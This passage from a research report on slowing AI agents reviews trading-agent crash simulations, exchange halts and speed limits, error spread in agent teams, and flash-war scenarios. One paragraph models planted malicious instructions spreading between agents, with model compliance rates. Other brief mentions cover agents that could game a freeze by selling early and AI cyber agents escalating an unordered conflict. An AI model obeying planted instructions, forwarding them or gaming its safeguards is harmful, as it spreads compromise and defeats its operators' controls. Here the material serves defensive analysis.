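| Hard limits on each agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze on agents' orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

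The comparison with the exchanges' pause is a little unfair, because much of the difference may come from the threshold. The freeze acts on a fall of about 20 cents, while the pause needs one of around $5. But an exchange could hardly halt all trading whenever a share fell by 20 cents, whereas the freeze stops only the agents and leaves the value traders free to buy. In a calm market, the freeze causes an average of 0.6 false alarms an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 with Gemini agents, whose trades move the price more. At a threshold of five standard deviations, these rates drop to 0.2 and 1.5, and the freeze and hard limits together still keep each fall within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

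The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what the agent does when it reaches the limit. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which sells the agent's shares at the same 3 percent loss instead of halting the agent. The first sales pushed other agents past their limits, those agents sold too, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Portfolio insurance had the same flaw in 1987. An investor who wants protection would reasonably ask for the stop-loss, as would many risk managers.

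The simulation results favour hard limits on each agent over slower agents. The limits do not depend on knowing how many agents there are, and a broker can install them without an exchange's help. With the limits alone, however, the headline still crashed the market in 6 percent of runs, because the agents sold before any of them had lost money. Partial adoption would be a bigger problem. If only half of 400 agents had a freeze, the other 200 would be enough to crash the market in about nine out of ten headline runs. Researchers, at least, have not yet widely adopted such limits. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents, and none describes a halt that works without waiting for the language model. Seven of the designs have public code, and none of it enforces a loss limit outside the model.

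### What the simulated market leaves out

Some of these results held up better than others under further testing. Wang and Saxena tried 15 versions of the market, including ones with fewer value traders, mixed models and agents with different investing styles. In all of them, the freeze and hard limits together kept every fall within 1.1 percentage points of the level without agents. In one check, Luna made each agent's decisions live for ten minutes after the headline, over about 10,000 calls, and 200 agents crashed the market in nine runs out of ten, as simulations using its recorded decisions had predicted. The evidence that agents amplify small shocks is weaker. With twice as many value traders, 400 DeepSeek agents barely deepened the fall after the 120,000-share sale. The Gemini result depends on so few recorded sales that resampling them changed the share of 800-agent runs that crashed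 after the 120,000-share sale from none to all.

The agent counts are for a thinly traded share. In a market five times deeper, a headline crash takes about 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena put this at about 1 percent of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 agents would have to trade the same share and make similar decisions.

A more basic limitation is that the simulated traders do not learn. The value traders act on the share's true value and keep buying however bad conditions look, which real buyers did not do in 2010. The agents also do not take the freeze into account. An agent that did might sell after a fall of 15 cents, before the freeze begins, and a manipulator might cause a 20-cent fall on purpose to lock out rivals' agents. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which studied markets made up entirely of AI agents, has similar gaps. It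 used one type of auction and an asset of constant value, and it warns that the agents' behaviour may change as new models appear.

Even so, Wang and Saxena describe their market's rules in more detail than is usual in this field. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested trading agents in simulated, historical or live markets. Only 47 reported transaction costs, and only 47 explained how orders were filled. A study that omits both provides little evidence about the effects of a delay, because a delay only changes when orders are filled and at what price.

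### Slower advice and more varied rules

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, ran a simulation that works in days instead of seconds. It models AI advisers that manage ordinary investors' savings across 20 large US companies, using returns from 1990 to 2022. The advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models, but Kohli, an independent researcher, used measurements of real language models to set how closely the advisers' opinions agree. The simulation measures the five-day fall in the whole market that the advisers themselves cause in the worst 1 percent of cases.

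Advisers that check every account daily and trade at once cause market falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by advisers with the same opinions that review each client monthly, on staggered dates, though the margin of error is wide. The harm also depends on the type of crisis. In a replay of the 2020 crash, advisers managing 10 percent of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points, while in a replay of 2008 they sold early and did not lower the market's low point. This agrees with the accident record, where delay was of little use against the slow crisis of 2008.

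Kohli then compared remedies. Spreading each trade over five days reduced the worst falls by 24 percent, and spreading it over ten days reduced them by 36 percent. Giving the advisers different risk settings, so that they do not all sell at the same signal, reduced them by 52 percent without delaying trades. A circuit breaker that capped the advisers' daily trading once it became heavy reduced them by between 27 and 59 percent, but the strictest version was in force on more than half of all days, making it effectively a standing limit. Combining five-day trades, varied settings and a moderate breaker reduced the worst falls by 63 percent at no measurable cost to clients, and the breaker was needed on only 0.7 percent of days.

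Dividing the clients among ten equal AI providers had no effect on these falls, because Kohli's advisers sell under common risk rules, which stay the same whichever model gives the opinions. The result therefore need not contradict Nagaraj and Lee, who argued that using different models lowers the risk of a shared fault. When the fault lay in one provider's model, false information caused a fall of about 1.05 percent if the provider served 80 percent of clients and 0.19 percent if it served 10 percent. Variety helps if the models differ in the decision that causes the fall. In Wang and Saxena's market, a mixture of the three models reduced the 2010-sized crash from 17.3 percent to 12.8, because a third of the agents copied Luna and did not sell on price.

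Kohli's results also show that simple equations can mislead. His own simplified theory predicted that slower trading would calm advisers who sell when prices become volatile but do little for those who sell after losses. In the full simulation, the opposite happened. Volatility rules respond mainly to turbulence that the advisers did not cause, so slower trading does not remove the signal to sell. Loss rules trigger large sales, and spreading those sales out reduces the losses that would trigger more selling.

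Fewer experiments vary the agents' sophistication. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained agents by trial and error on cryptocurrency prices. Agents rewarded for following the crowd produced the most frequent but shortest episodes of stress, while agents rewarded for manipulation produced the fewest but most persistent. Zheng takes this as a reason to regulate particular behaviours instead of capping volatility or turnover for everyone, though a pilot on three currencies is weak evidence for this. More capable agents may also cause other problems. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy whatever is rising.

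The central-bank experiments that Breeden mentioned are part of *Project Logos* (2026), a project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). It will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. Among other things, it aims to find out whether stress makes the models' decisions more alike and how interventions change those decisions. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and has published no results from it. The project could fill a gap in the evidence if the managers know about the interventions and can adjust to them.

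### Markets with people in them

People adjust to new rules, which is the main reason to test rules on them. In laboratory markets, volunteers trade for real money under rules the experimenter chooses. In *Experiments in high-frequency trading* (2020), the economists Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas let volunteers pay for a faster connection to an exchange. Some groups traded continuously, as on most real exchanges. Others traded in batch auctions, where the exchange collects orders for a short interval and executes them together at one price. The batch groups spent less on speed, exploited one another's outdated prices less and had lower trading costs. Temporary shocks also disturbed their markets less, the finding most relevant to the concern about cascades.

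Speed bumps did less well. Mariana Khapko and Marius Zoican, in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency investment?* (2021), found that delaying every order did not reduce what volunteers spent on speed. When all orders are delayed equally, the fastest trader still arrives first. Spending fell by about a fifth when the delay applied only to orders that trade against existing offers, which gave the people who posted those offers time to update them. Neither experiment tried to produce a crash, so both are better evidence about the race for speed than about stability.

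An older experiment tested trading halts. *An experimental study of circuit breakers* (2001), by Lucy Ackert, Bryan Church and Narayanan Jayaraman, compared markets with no interruptions, markets with temporary halts and markets that closed for the rest of the session. The halts and closures did not bring prices any closer to the asset's true value. When a closure was possible, people traded earlier to avoid being caught by it. The simulations leave out this reaction, and an experiment with only nine markets cannot show how large it would be on a real exchange. It is unknown whether AI agents would also trade early, but a model capable of reading an exchange's rulebook could presumably work out that strategy.

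### Errors that agents pass to one another

Outside finance, researchers have mostly studied how mistakes and malicious instructions spread through teams of agents. Agents can also converge with very little encouragement. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents choosing between two meaningless options came to agree, although nobody had told them to or rewarded them for it.

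Where an error starts can matter more than the error itself. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes tests on teams in which a central agent coordinates several workers. The researchers planted an error with either the coordinator or a worker. In teams built with LangGraph, a common software framework, an error planted with the coordinator made the whole system fail every time, whereas a worker's error spreads only if the coordinator accepts it. However, Reid and colleagues note that agents tend to lose track of a team's overall objective and pass faulty work along unchecked. Checking the coordinator's messages would be much less burdensome than slowing every link, though it would do nothing for agents that have no coordinator.

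Wang and Saxena used measured success rates to estimate R for malicious instructions, meaning the average number of agents that each compromised agent compromises. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 followed planted instructions in 10.7 percent of cases, the lowest rate among the leading models compared. If ten agents read every message, R is 1.07, just above the threshold for a large outbreak. With 20 readers, one compromised agent has an 85 percent chance of starting an outbreak that does not die out. These figures are on the high side because they assume that every agent that obeys the instruction also forwards it. They still suggest that capping how many agents can read a message may limit the spread as much as using a considerably more resistant model.

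A cap on messages might work as well as a cap on links. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that if each agent may send only a fixed number of messages, extra links divide the same total exposure among more recipients. Without such a limit, an experiment that adds links also adds traffic, making it hard to tell which one spread the error.

These experiments vary the connections between agents and where a fault starts far more than the time between messages, so they provide little evidence on whether a delay would contain a fault. They may help with choosing the connections. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) presents a method that measures how single agents respond to faulty input and then predicts how strongly a whole team will spread errors. In tests across several models and team designs, the method identified which arrangements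 spread errors more than others. That is enough for a developer choosing between two designs, but a regulator who wants to keep R below 1 needs its actual value. If the agents have separate owners, every owner would first have to agree to the measurement.

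## What speed limits and trading halts have done in financial markets

Stock exchanges keep a time-stamped record of every order, so when an exchange adds a delay, a fee or a pause, economists can measure what changes. Unlike most simulations, the record includes the reactions of traders who knew about the rule and had money at stake. The main weakness of this evidence is that exchanges seldom change only one thing at a time.

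### The race to trade on stale prices

Most of the standing limits in share trading target a race between market makers and other fast firms. A market maker continuously offers to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between its two prices, called the spread. When news arrives, its posted prices are briefly out of date, and it tries to cancel them before other firms can trade against them. Traders call trading against these outdated prices sniping or latency arbitrage.

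Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $10.01 when news raises their value to $10.05. Nine rivals, all as fast as the market maker, try to buy the shares while it tries to cancel the offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so each of the ten firms has an equal chance of being first. The market maker loses $40 nine times in ten, an average loss of $36 per piece of news. If it sells 10,000 shares to ordinary investors between such events, it has to charge them an extra 0.36 cents a share to cover the loss. A firm that was slightly faster than the others would win almost every time, so all ten keep paying for faster equipment.

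*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributed the race for speed to the design of the exchange and proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. If there are too few shares to fill every order at the auction's single price, the exchange divides them in proportion to order size (*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026), so arriving first within the interval brings no advantage.

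In the example, the news now arrives at a random moment within the tenth of a second, so the market maker nearly always has time to cancel before the auction. Reacting a ten-thousandth of a second faster helps its rivals only when the news arrives so late that their orders make the auction and the cancellation does not, which happens about once in a thousand times. Even then, nine firms want the same 1,000 shares, and each has a reason to outbid the others. This pushes the auction price close to $10.05, so the market maker loses very little.

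The batch interval has to be much longer than the differences in speed between traders. *Libra* (2019), which describes a rival way of matching orders, gives the example of a trader one millisecond slower than a competitor in a market with two-millisecond batches. The slower trader gets into the same batch half the time and then has an even chance, so it wins a quarter of the opportunities. By the same calculation, a batch of 100 milliseconds would raise its share to 49.5 percent.

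For years nobody could measure the race properly because ordinary market records leave out failed orders, including those that lose a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used a legal request to obtain every message that the London Stock Exchange received or sent over nine weeks in 2015 for the shares of 350 large companies. The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived after the loser's but won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

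A typical race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for roughly 22 percent of all trading in those shares, and six firms won 82 percent of the races. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at 53 cents on every $10,000 traded outside races. From this they calculated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent, and that around $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide. The 17 percent is an inference about a market without races, and the worldwide figure extends London's results to other countries. Both are reasonable, but a switch between the two designs is a better test.

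### Taiwan gives up its five-second auctions

Until 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only large exchange that traded mainly through batch auctions, which it held every five seconds. On 23 March 2020 it switched to continuous trading. TWSE's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024) presents the change as a gain in efficiency and transparency that also let the exchange offer more types of order. Budish and colleagues wanted the opposite reform, but the switch still tests their prediction, because if they are right, sniping should have increased.

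*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared Taiwan's 100 largest shares with similar shares in South Korea. Taiwan switched to continuous trading just after the pandemic had unsettled markets everywhere. South Korea had a similar outbreak and public health response, so its shares give some idea of what would have happened in Taiwan without the switch. The main comparison also left out February, March and April.

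They measured sniping losses by how far the price moved against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade. These losses rose by 36 percent relative to South Korea. Part of the rise was offset by a fall of about 11 percent in market makers' other costs and profits, perhaps because market makers could now adjust their holdings at any moment. Investors paid 5.1 percent more to trade, which would raise the cost of buying and later selling $10,000 of shares from about $22.40 to $23.50. The increase came from heavily traded shares, while the two effects cancelled out in less traded ones. Tests of how accurately prices reflected information gave mixed results.

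By contrast, *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), from the large market maker Citadel Securities, lists narrower spreads and more stable prices among the effects of moving to continuous trading. The firm has an obvious interest in the answer. But the comparison is difficult, because an auction market has no standing quotes, and Indriawan and colleagues had to treat the best unfilled orders after each auction as quotes. A different convention might change the size of the effect. It seems fairly safe to conclude that a five-second wait did not make trading much more expensive, which is surprising because the wait was far longer than the races it prevented, which last a few millionths of a second.

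Both sides agree that the switch increased trading volume. Exchanges earn more when people trade more, so an exchange may prefer continuous trading even if investors would do better without it. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) examines these incentives. In Europe, several exchanges let traders choose between batch auctions and continuous trading. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2021) linked these auctions to lower sniping losses. But the auctions had grown because regulators restricted private trading venues, and the damage from that restriction outweighed the benefit from the auctions.

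None of this shows whether batching would make a crash less severe. Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in a letter to the CFTC that it would make very brief crashes less likely, because market makers who no longer fear snipers would offer more shares at each price. Ravi Jagannathan tested the idea by running orders from a continuous market through a series of auctions. Trades and prices were nearly the same as in the continuous market when the auctions were one second apart, but crashes were significantly less severe when they were one minute apart. The test could not show how traders would have changed their orders in response to batching. Still, the interval needed to end a race between computers is probably far too short to calm a panic. This agrees with Wang and Saxena's simulations, where the delays that made a difference were minutes long.

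### Delaying everyone and delaying some

A simpler limit is to delay each order briefly before it reaches the market. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. According to an SEC order, it does this by lengthening the physical path that the signals travel.

Giving everyone the same delay does not change who arrives first, which is why it did not reduce spending on speed in Khapko and Zoican's laboratory markets. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Value of a Millisecond* that a random delay for everyone could be worse, because traders would send many copies of an order in the hope that one would get a short delay.

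IEX's delay has an effect because IEX exempts its own computers from it. Many investors leave hidden orders on IEX that follow the best price available across all exchanges. IEX updates the prices of these orders immediately, so the stale price is gone by the time a sniper's order gets through the 350-microsecond delay. About 80 percent of IEX's trading came from hidden orders, according to Chen and colleagues, so in practice the seemingly uniform delay fell mostly on snipers.

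When IEX became a full exchange, it added shares in alphabetical order. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, used this as a natural experiment, since a company's name should not affect how its shares trade. Trading costs and sniping losses fell on average, and costs fell further in shares that had traded more on IEX. But the delay may not explain all of the improvement. Hu suggests that it may be related to the way large orders sweep across several venues, which changed when IEX gained its new status.

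The SEC approved IEX's application partly because it judged that such a short delay hardly matters, and its staff set one millisecond as the upper limit for delays of this kind. A person needs a few hundred milliseconds to react to a flash of light, so the delays that US regulators have accepted on share exchanges are useful only to other automated systems.

In September 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced an openly unequal delay, holding most orders for a random one to three milliseconds. Traders who paid a higher fee and posted a large enough offer could enter and cancel it without waiting. Suppose a pension fund wants 3,000 shares and sees 1,000 on offer at the same price on each of three exchanges, including Alpha. Its broker sends orders to all three at once, and the orders on the other two exchanges are filled immediately. The seller on Alpha sees those trades, guesses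 that a large buyer is active, and withdraws its offer while the third order is still waiting. The fund then has to pay more for its last 1,000 shares.

Chen and colleagues found evidence of such withdrawals. Sellers on Alpha made more money. Sellers elsewhere were left with a larger share of the risky trades and widened their spreads to compensate. Across the main Canadian exchanges, the spread that traders actually paid rose by 0.17 cents a share, or $1.70 for someone who bought 1,000 shares and later sold them. The increase was concentrated in higher-priced shares with few orders waiting, where advance warning of a large buyer is most valuable.

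Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, studied the same change and found no evidence that it raised costs across the market. The researchers, who worked at the Bank of Canada and at IIROC, the Canadian investment industry's regulator, had records that identified individual trading desks, which made it easier to separate small investors' orders from everyone else's. They found that spreads narrowed slightly and the average trade size grew by about 5 percent. On the day it introduced the delay, Alpha also changed its fees and lost the legal protection that had obliged brokers to consider its prices, so neither team could isolate the delay's effect. Anderson and colleagues had the better data, and the safest conclusion is that any cost to the wider market was small.

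The two teams agree that the exemption gives sellers on Alpha a moment to cancel ahead of a large order. Alpha has since replaced the random delay with a fixed delay of one millisecond (TSX, 2023), which makes it easier for a broker to time its orders to reach every exchange together. In the United States, SEC staff approved an unequal delay at the Chicago Stock Exchange in October 2017, but the commissioners put the approval on hold eight days later and the delay never took effect. The consultancy Greenwich Associates believes the main obstacle was that brokers would have been legally required to respect prices on an exchange that treated some of them worse than others.

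### A fee on every message

Canada has also tested a charge on each message, which resembles the micro-tax that Tomašev and colleagues suggest for AI agents. IIROC recovers the cost of policing the market from the firms that trade in it. Until April 2012 it charged them only for trades. It then began charging about 0.022 cents for every message, including cancellations and changes to orders.

That fee is less than a quarter of the 0.1 cents used earlier to illustrate the tax on agents, yet message traffic fell by about 30 percent within a month (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013, *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*). A market maker earned a rebate of about 63 cents on a typical trade of 200 shares. If it sent 1,000 messages per trade, the fee took 22 cents of that. Malinova and colleagues also note that firms could not calculate the fee in advance, because it depended on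 how many messages everyone else sent. Some of the reduction may have been a response to that uncertainty.

The fee also made trading more expensive. Spreads rose by 9 percent because market makers send many messages to keep their prices up to date. When each message costs money, they update less often, lose more to snipers, and pass the loss on to investors. Versions of the study differ on which investors paid more. In the 2013 version, the cost of trading at the posted price rose for institutions but not for small investors. Another version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2012), put the rise in spreads at 13 percent and found that small investors paid more too.

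Large investors may have gained from the fee in one respect. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) found that spreads widened after the fee, but big institutional orders moved prices less than before. Fast traders who send fewer messages are presumably less able to detect a big order and trade ahead of it.

A tiny fee can therefore reduce traffic a great deal, but it discourages corrections as well as unnecessary messages. An agent that pays for every message has a small reason not to cancel a mistaken booking, or not to tell its partners that it sent them a wrong figure. Any fee on agents' messages should exempt cancellations and corrections.

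### The half-second rule that Europe dropped

In 2012 the European Parliament voted to require every order to stay open for at least 500 milliseconds. The rule's supporters wanted to stop traders from flooding exchanges with orders that they cancelled almost at once, which made the supply of shares look larger than it was. Half a second is at least 50,000 times as long as the usual winning margin in London's races. The rule would have delayed traders trying to cancel their orders, but not traders trying to buy or sell against those orders.

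In the earlier example, the market maker that offered 1,000 shares at $10.01 had one chance in ten of escaping. Under a minimum order life, it would have no chance if the news arrived just after it posted the offer, because even a fairly slow rival could take the shares before the market maker was allowed to cancel. The market maker would have to charge for that risk or stop posting offers. A UK government review of computer trading reported in October 2012 that its academic contributors were unanimously doubtful about minimum order lives, largely because these favour those who trade against an offer over those who post it.

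That objection seems to have prevailed. The law that EU negotiators agreed in 2014 left out the 500-millisecond requirement and relied on other measures, including limits on the ratio of orders to trades and compulsory testing of trading programs. France had already chosen a milder deterrent. According to the Tax Policy Center, it taxes automated traders who change or cancel more than 80 percent of their day's orders within half a second. The tax is 0.01 percent of the value above that threshold. A trader who placed €100 million of orders and cancelled €95 million of them within half a second would pay €1,500.

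The four kinds of delay differ in whether they hold up the trade, the cancellation or both:

| Rule | A trade against a posted offer | Cancelling the offer | Effect on whoever posted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same delay for everyone | Waits | Waits equally long | The race goes on as before |
| Delay on some orders | Waits | Takes effect at once | Time to escape |
| Batch auction | Waits for the auction | Takes effect until the auction | Time to escape, except at the last instant |
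| Minimum order life | Takes effect at once | Has to wait | Exposed to slow rivals as well as fast ones |

Cancelling a stale price corrects an error. Of these rules, only the minimum order life deliberately delays cancellations without also slowing trades, which makes it a practical example of the theoretical point about delayed corrections.

### How the US pause works

Exchanges designed their trading halts for larger and slower disruptions. After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges first tried a rule that paused trading in a share once its price had moved too far. They later replaced it with Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents trades at extreme prices. Moise and Flaherty (2017) assessed the system's early record in a paper for the SEC.

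Limit Up-Limit Down, the single-share pause that Wang and Saxena simulated, sets a price band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, as NYSE explains. The band extends 5 percent above and below that average for shares above $3 in the largest companies, and 10 percent for most others, according to Cboe's *Limit Up Limit Down FAQs*. If a large company's share has averaged $25, exchanges may execute orders for it only between $23.75 and $26.25.

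If heavy selling brings the lowest offer down to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues normally if buyers take all the shares offered at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, before the countdown ends. Otherwise, under the LULD Plan, the share's home exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five. Trading then restarts with an auction.

The countdown helps to separate mistakes from news. Other traders will probably buy a share within seconds if its price is low because of a typing error, but they won't if the company has lost a lawsuit. The SEC's order in the Federal Register (2013) describes the pauses as a way to accommodate "more fundamental price moves", as opposed to errors and brief shortages of buyers. The pause also applies to every US exchange, so shares can't keep falling on one exchange after trading has slowed on another, as some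 did in 2010.

In *How effective are trading pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath used detailed Nasdaq order records to measure the effects of US trading pauses. Pauses tended to break the price trend that had triggered them and helped the market find an accurate price. But afterwards, prices swung more and spreads were wider than they would have been without a pause. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause, so the rule affected trading even on days without one. On this evidence, a halt works better as a chance to gather orders and information than as a chance for traders to cool off, which is its usual justification.

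### A morning of 1,278 halts

On 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after a fall in Chinese shares. There were 1,278 automatic trading pauses that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves.

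A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this, they need to know what the basket is worth. That morning, nearly half of the shares that the funds held opened late on the New York Stock Exchange because of the exchange's own safeguards against a disorderly opening. If a fund had closed at $100, a trader could not tell whether its basket was now worth $96 or $90, and could not sell the shares to offset buying the fund. A cautious trader would bid $80 or not bid at all. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

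So one safeguard delayed trading in the shares, which helped push the funds' prices down, and a second safeguard then repeatedly halted trading in the funds. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports the SEC's finding that opening procedures and trading rules had made the swings worse. This explanation is incomplete, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile even though all its shares opened on time, and 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no pause at all.

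The case shows a risk of halts in any system of systems, because stopping one part removes information that other parts use to correct themselves. It would be safer to halt closely linked parts together, or to keep publishing the best available estimate for the part that has stopped. Exchanges later changed how paused shares reopen. In a more recent amendment to the LULD Plan, they proposed moving nearly all exchange-traded products into the group with the narrower bands.

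The safeguard can also fail by itself, which fits Perrow's argument that safety devices can become a new source of accidents. On 3 June 2024, a software fault at the service that calculates the price bands caused mistaken trading pauses in dozens of US shares. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, worth over $600,000 each, briefly appeared to have lost more than 99 percent of their value. The New York Stock Exchange fixed the problem within about two hours and cancelled the trades made at clearly wrong prices.

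### The rush before the doors close

China had a worse experience with the circuit breaker it introduced for its whole share market on 4 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved by 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 percent.

The index fell by 5 percent on the first afternoon, which halted trading. About seven minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7 percent and the market closed. On 7 January the first halt came less than a quarter of an hour after the opening and the second within about two minutes of the restart, so investors could trade for only roughly 15 minutes in all. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days.

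The two thresholds were too close together. After a 5 percent fall, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would stop them from selling, so it made sense to sell at once. Economists call this a magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the threshold. Traders in a laboratory experiment by Ackert, Church and Jayaraman also hurried when a closure was possible.

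In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (*Journal of Finance*, 2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing explained how this can happen even if nobody panics. Their model has optimists, who borrow money to buy shares, and pessimists. Suppose an optimist has $100, borrows $300 and holds $400 of shares. As long as the market stays open, the optimist can sell gradually if prices fall. If the market might close and reopen 30 percent lower, the optimist can hold only about $333 of shares without risking ruin, and so must sell about $67 of them before the closure. Every other optimist is in the same position, and the buyers are pessimists who will pay only a low price. In the model, a circuit breaker therefore lowers prices and makes them more volatile, which makes the market more likely to reach the threshold that triggers a closure.

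China's four days fit this account but do not prove it. Share prices were already falling because of worries about the currency and the economy, and a temporary ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end. After the circuit breaker was suspended, the same index still fell by about 5 percent on 11 January and 6 percent on 26 January. Chinese share prices also moved by 5 percent fairly often, so the first threshold did not mark an emergency.

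The United States has a similar rule with wider gaps between thresholds. A fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 index stops all share trading for 15 minutes, as does a fall of 13 percent, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The first threshold stopped trading on four days in March 2020. The market never reached the second, although it closed down 12 percent on 16 March. An industry working group that reviewed those days concluded that the halts had worked as intended and had probably calmed the market. The exchanges took part in that review, and nobody can know how the market would have moved without the halts. Even so, the contrast with China suggests that a circuit breaker needs a first threshold well outside normal movements and a second far beyond the first.

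It also lends some support to the secret thresholds that Tomašev and colleagues want for AI agents, because traders cannot rush to trade before a closure if they don't know what will trigger it. But agents that fear a halt at any moment might start to leave much earlier.

### From exchanges to AI agents

The batch auction is probably the most useful of these rules for AI agents that shop or trade. These agents are likely to race for underpriced flights, concert tickets and spare server capacity much as trading programs race for stale prices. A marketplace could end that race by collecting requests for a few seconds and settling them together. A batch could also help with the insurance market that Reid and colleagues describe, where every agent rushes to the cheapest seller. If a seller has room for 1,000 customers and 5,000 agents apply in one batch, the seller learns about all 5,000 before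 accepting anyone. The marketplace can then find a single price at which 1,000 of them still want to buy, or divide the customers among several sellers.

There is much less evidence on whether these measures prevent disasters. Regulators and exchanges adopted the standing limits mainly to make trading fairer or cheaper, so economists measured spreads, volumes and sniping losses. A rule could improve all three without changing the chance of a collapse. Trading halts are closer to disaster prevention, but they are designed to contain price swings, and they have operated on only a few really dangerous days.

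Exchanges also have advantages that most networks of agents lack. They know their members, and they can see every order in a share and stop trading in it with one instruction. An auction then gives them a good way to restart, because it finds a price at which as many of the waiting orders as possible can trade. Suppose instead that an operator pauses the agents that schedule deliveries for several hundred shops. Requests pile up during the pause, the operator has no single number for judging when it is safe to resume, and releasing the whole backlog at once could cause another surge. The operator would need a plan for restarting in stages before using the pause.

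Exchanges can also undo some of the damage. They cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices after the 2010 flash crash, and did the same for trades in Berkshire Hathaway shares in 2024. A marketplace can't reverse every harm this way, since it can't recall private data that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

The controlled market that Tomašev and colleagues propose would have many of an exchange's advantages, including verified owners and an operator who can pause everyone. Agents that deal with one another across the open internet have no such operator. A platform that slowed them down would be in much the same position as TSX Alpha, which introduced a delay and new fees while the other exchanges continued at full speed. TSX Alpha's share of Canadian trading fell from nearly 15 percent to about 4 percent in the week after the change.

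## War games and proposals to slow military systems

Opposing armies, like AI agents on the open internet, have no shared operator that could pause them all. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, uses the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated forces escalate faster than leaders can intervene. He wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that markets limit crashes with circuit breakers, but battlefields have none. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he repeated the warning and said that militaries feel pressure to speed up because their rivals do.

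### How a false alarm could become a battle

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) describe two swarms of armed autonomous drones deployed close together in a crisis. Once someone activates the drones, they select and attack targets without further human intervention. Each swarm's software has to react to signs of attack within a split second, because drones that wait may be destroyed before they can fire. If one swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and shoots, the other detects a real attack and shoots back. Neither side can rehearse this exchange, because it cannot test its software against its enemy's.

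Altmann and Sauer compare this with the flash crash and with a 2011 case in which two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. One of the sellers eventually noticed, before anyone had bought the book. People also caught the false alarms of the Cold War, when early-warning systems mistook sunlight on clouds or a training tape for a nuclear attack. They had time to check because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

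The comparison with markets is imperfect because a drone takes time to reach its target, while a sell order is only a message. At 30 metres a second, a drone needs about half a minute to cover one kilometre and more than five minutes to cover ten. Keeping swarms apart would therefore give commanders time to react, much as separation rules do for air traffic. Cyberattacks, however, have almost no travel time. In an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin and colleagues imagine two states whose AI agents attack and defend computer networks. The attacking agent learns that aggression gets it into networks sooner, the defending agent learns that striking back works better than blocking, and the two states end up in a conflict that neither government ordered.

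Altmann and Sauer also expect an arms race. Autonomy depends largely on software, which is easy to copy or steal, so other states would soon follow the first to deploy it. Swarms would also make attacking first more attractive, because they are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and can come from many directions at once. Even a small chance that a swarm could disable nuclear command systems would make the other side more nervous in a crisis. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking about rivals who hand control to machines: if "their decisions are bad, but they're faster, how would we respond?"

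### What each remedy would slow

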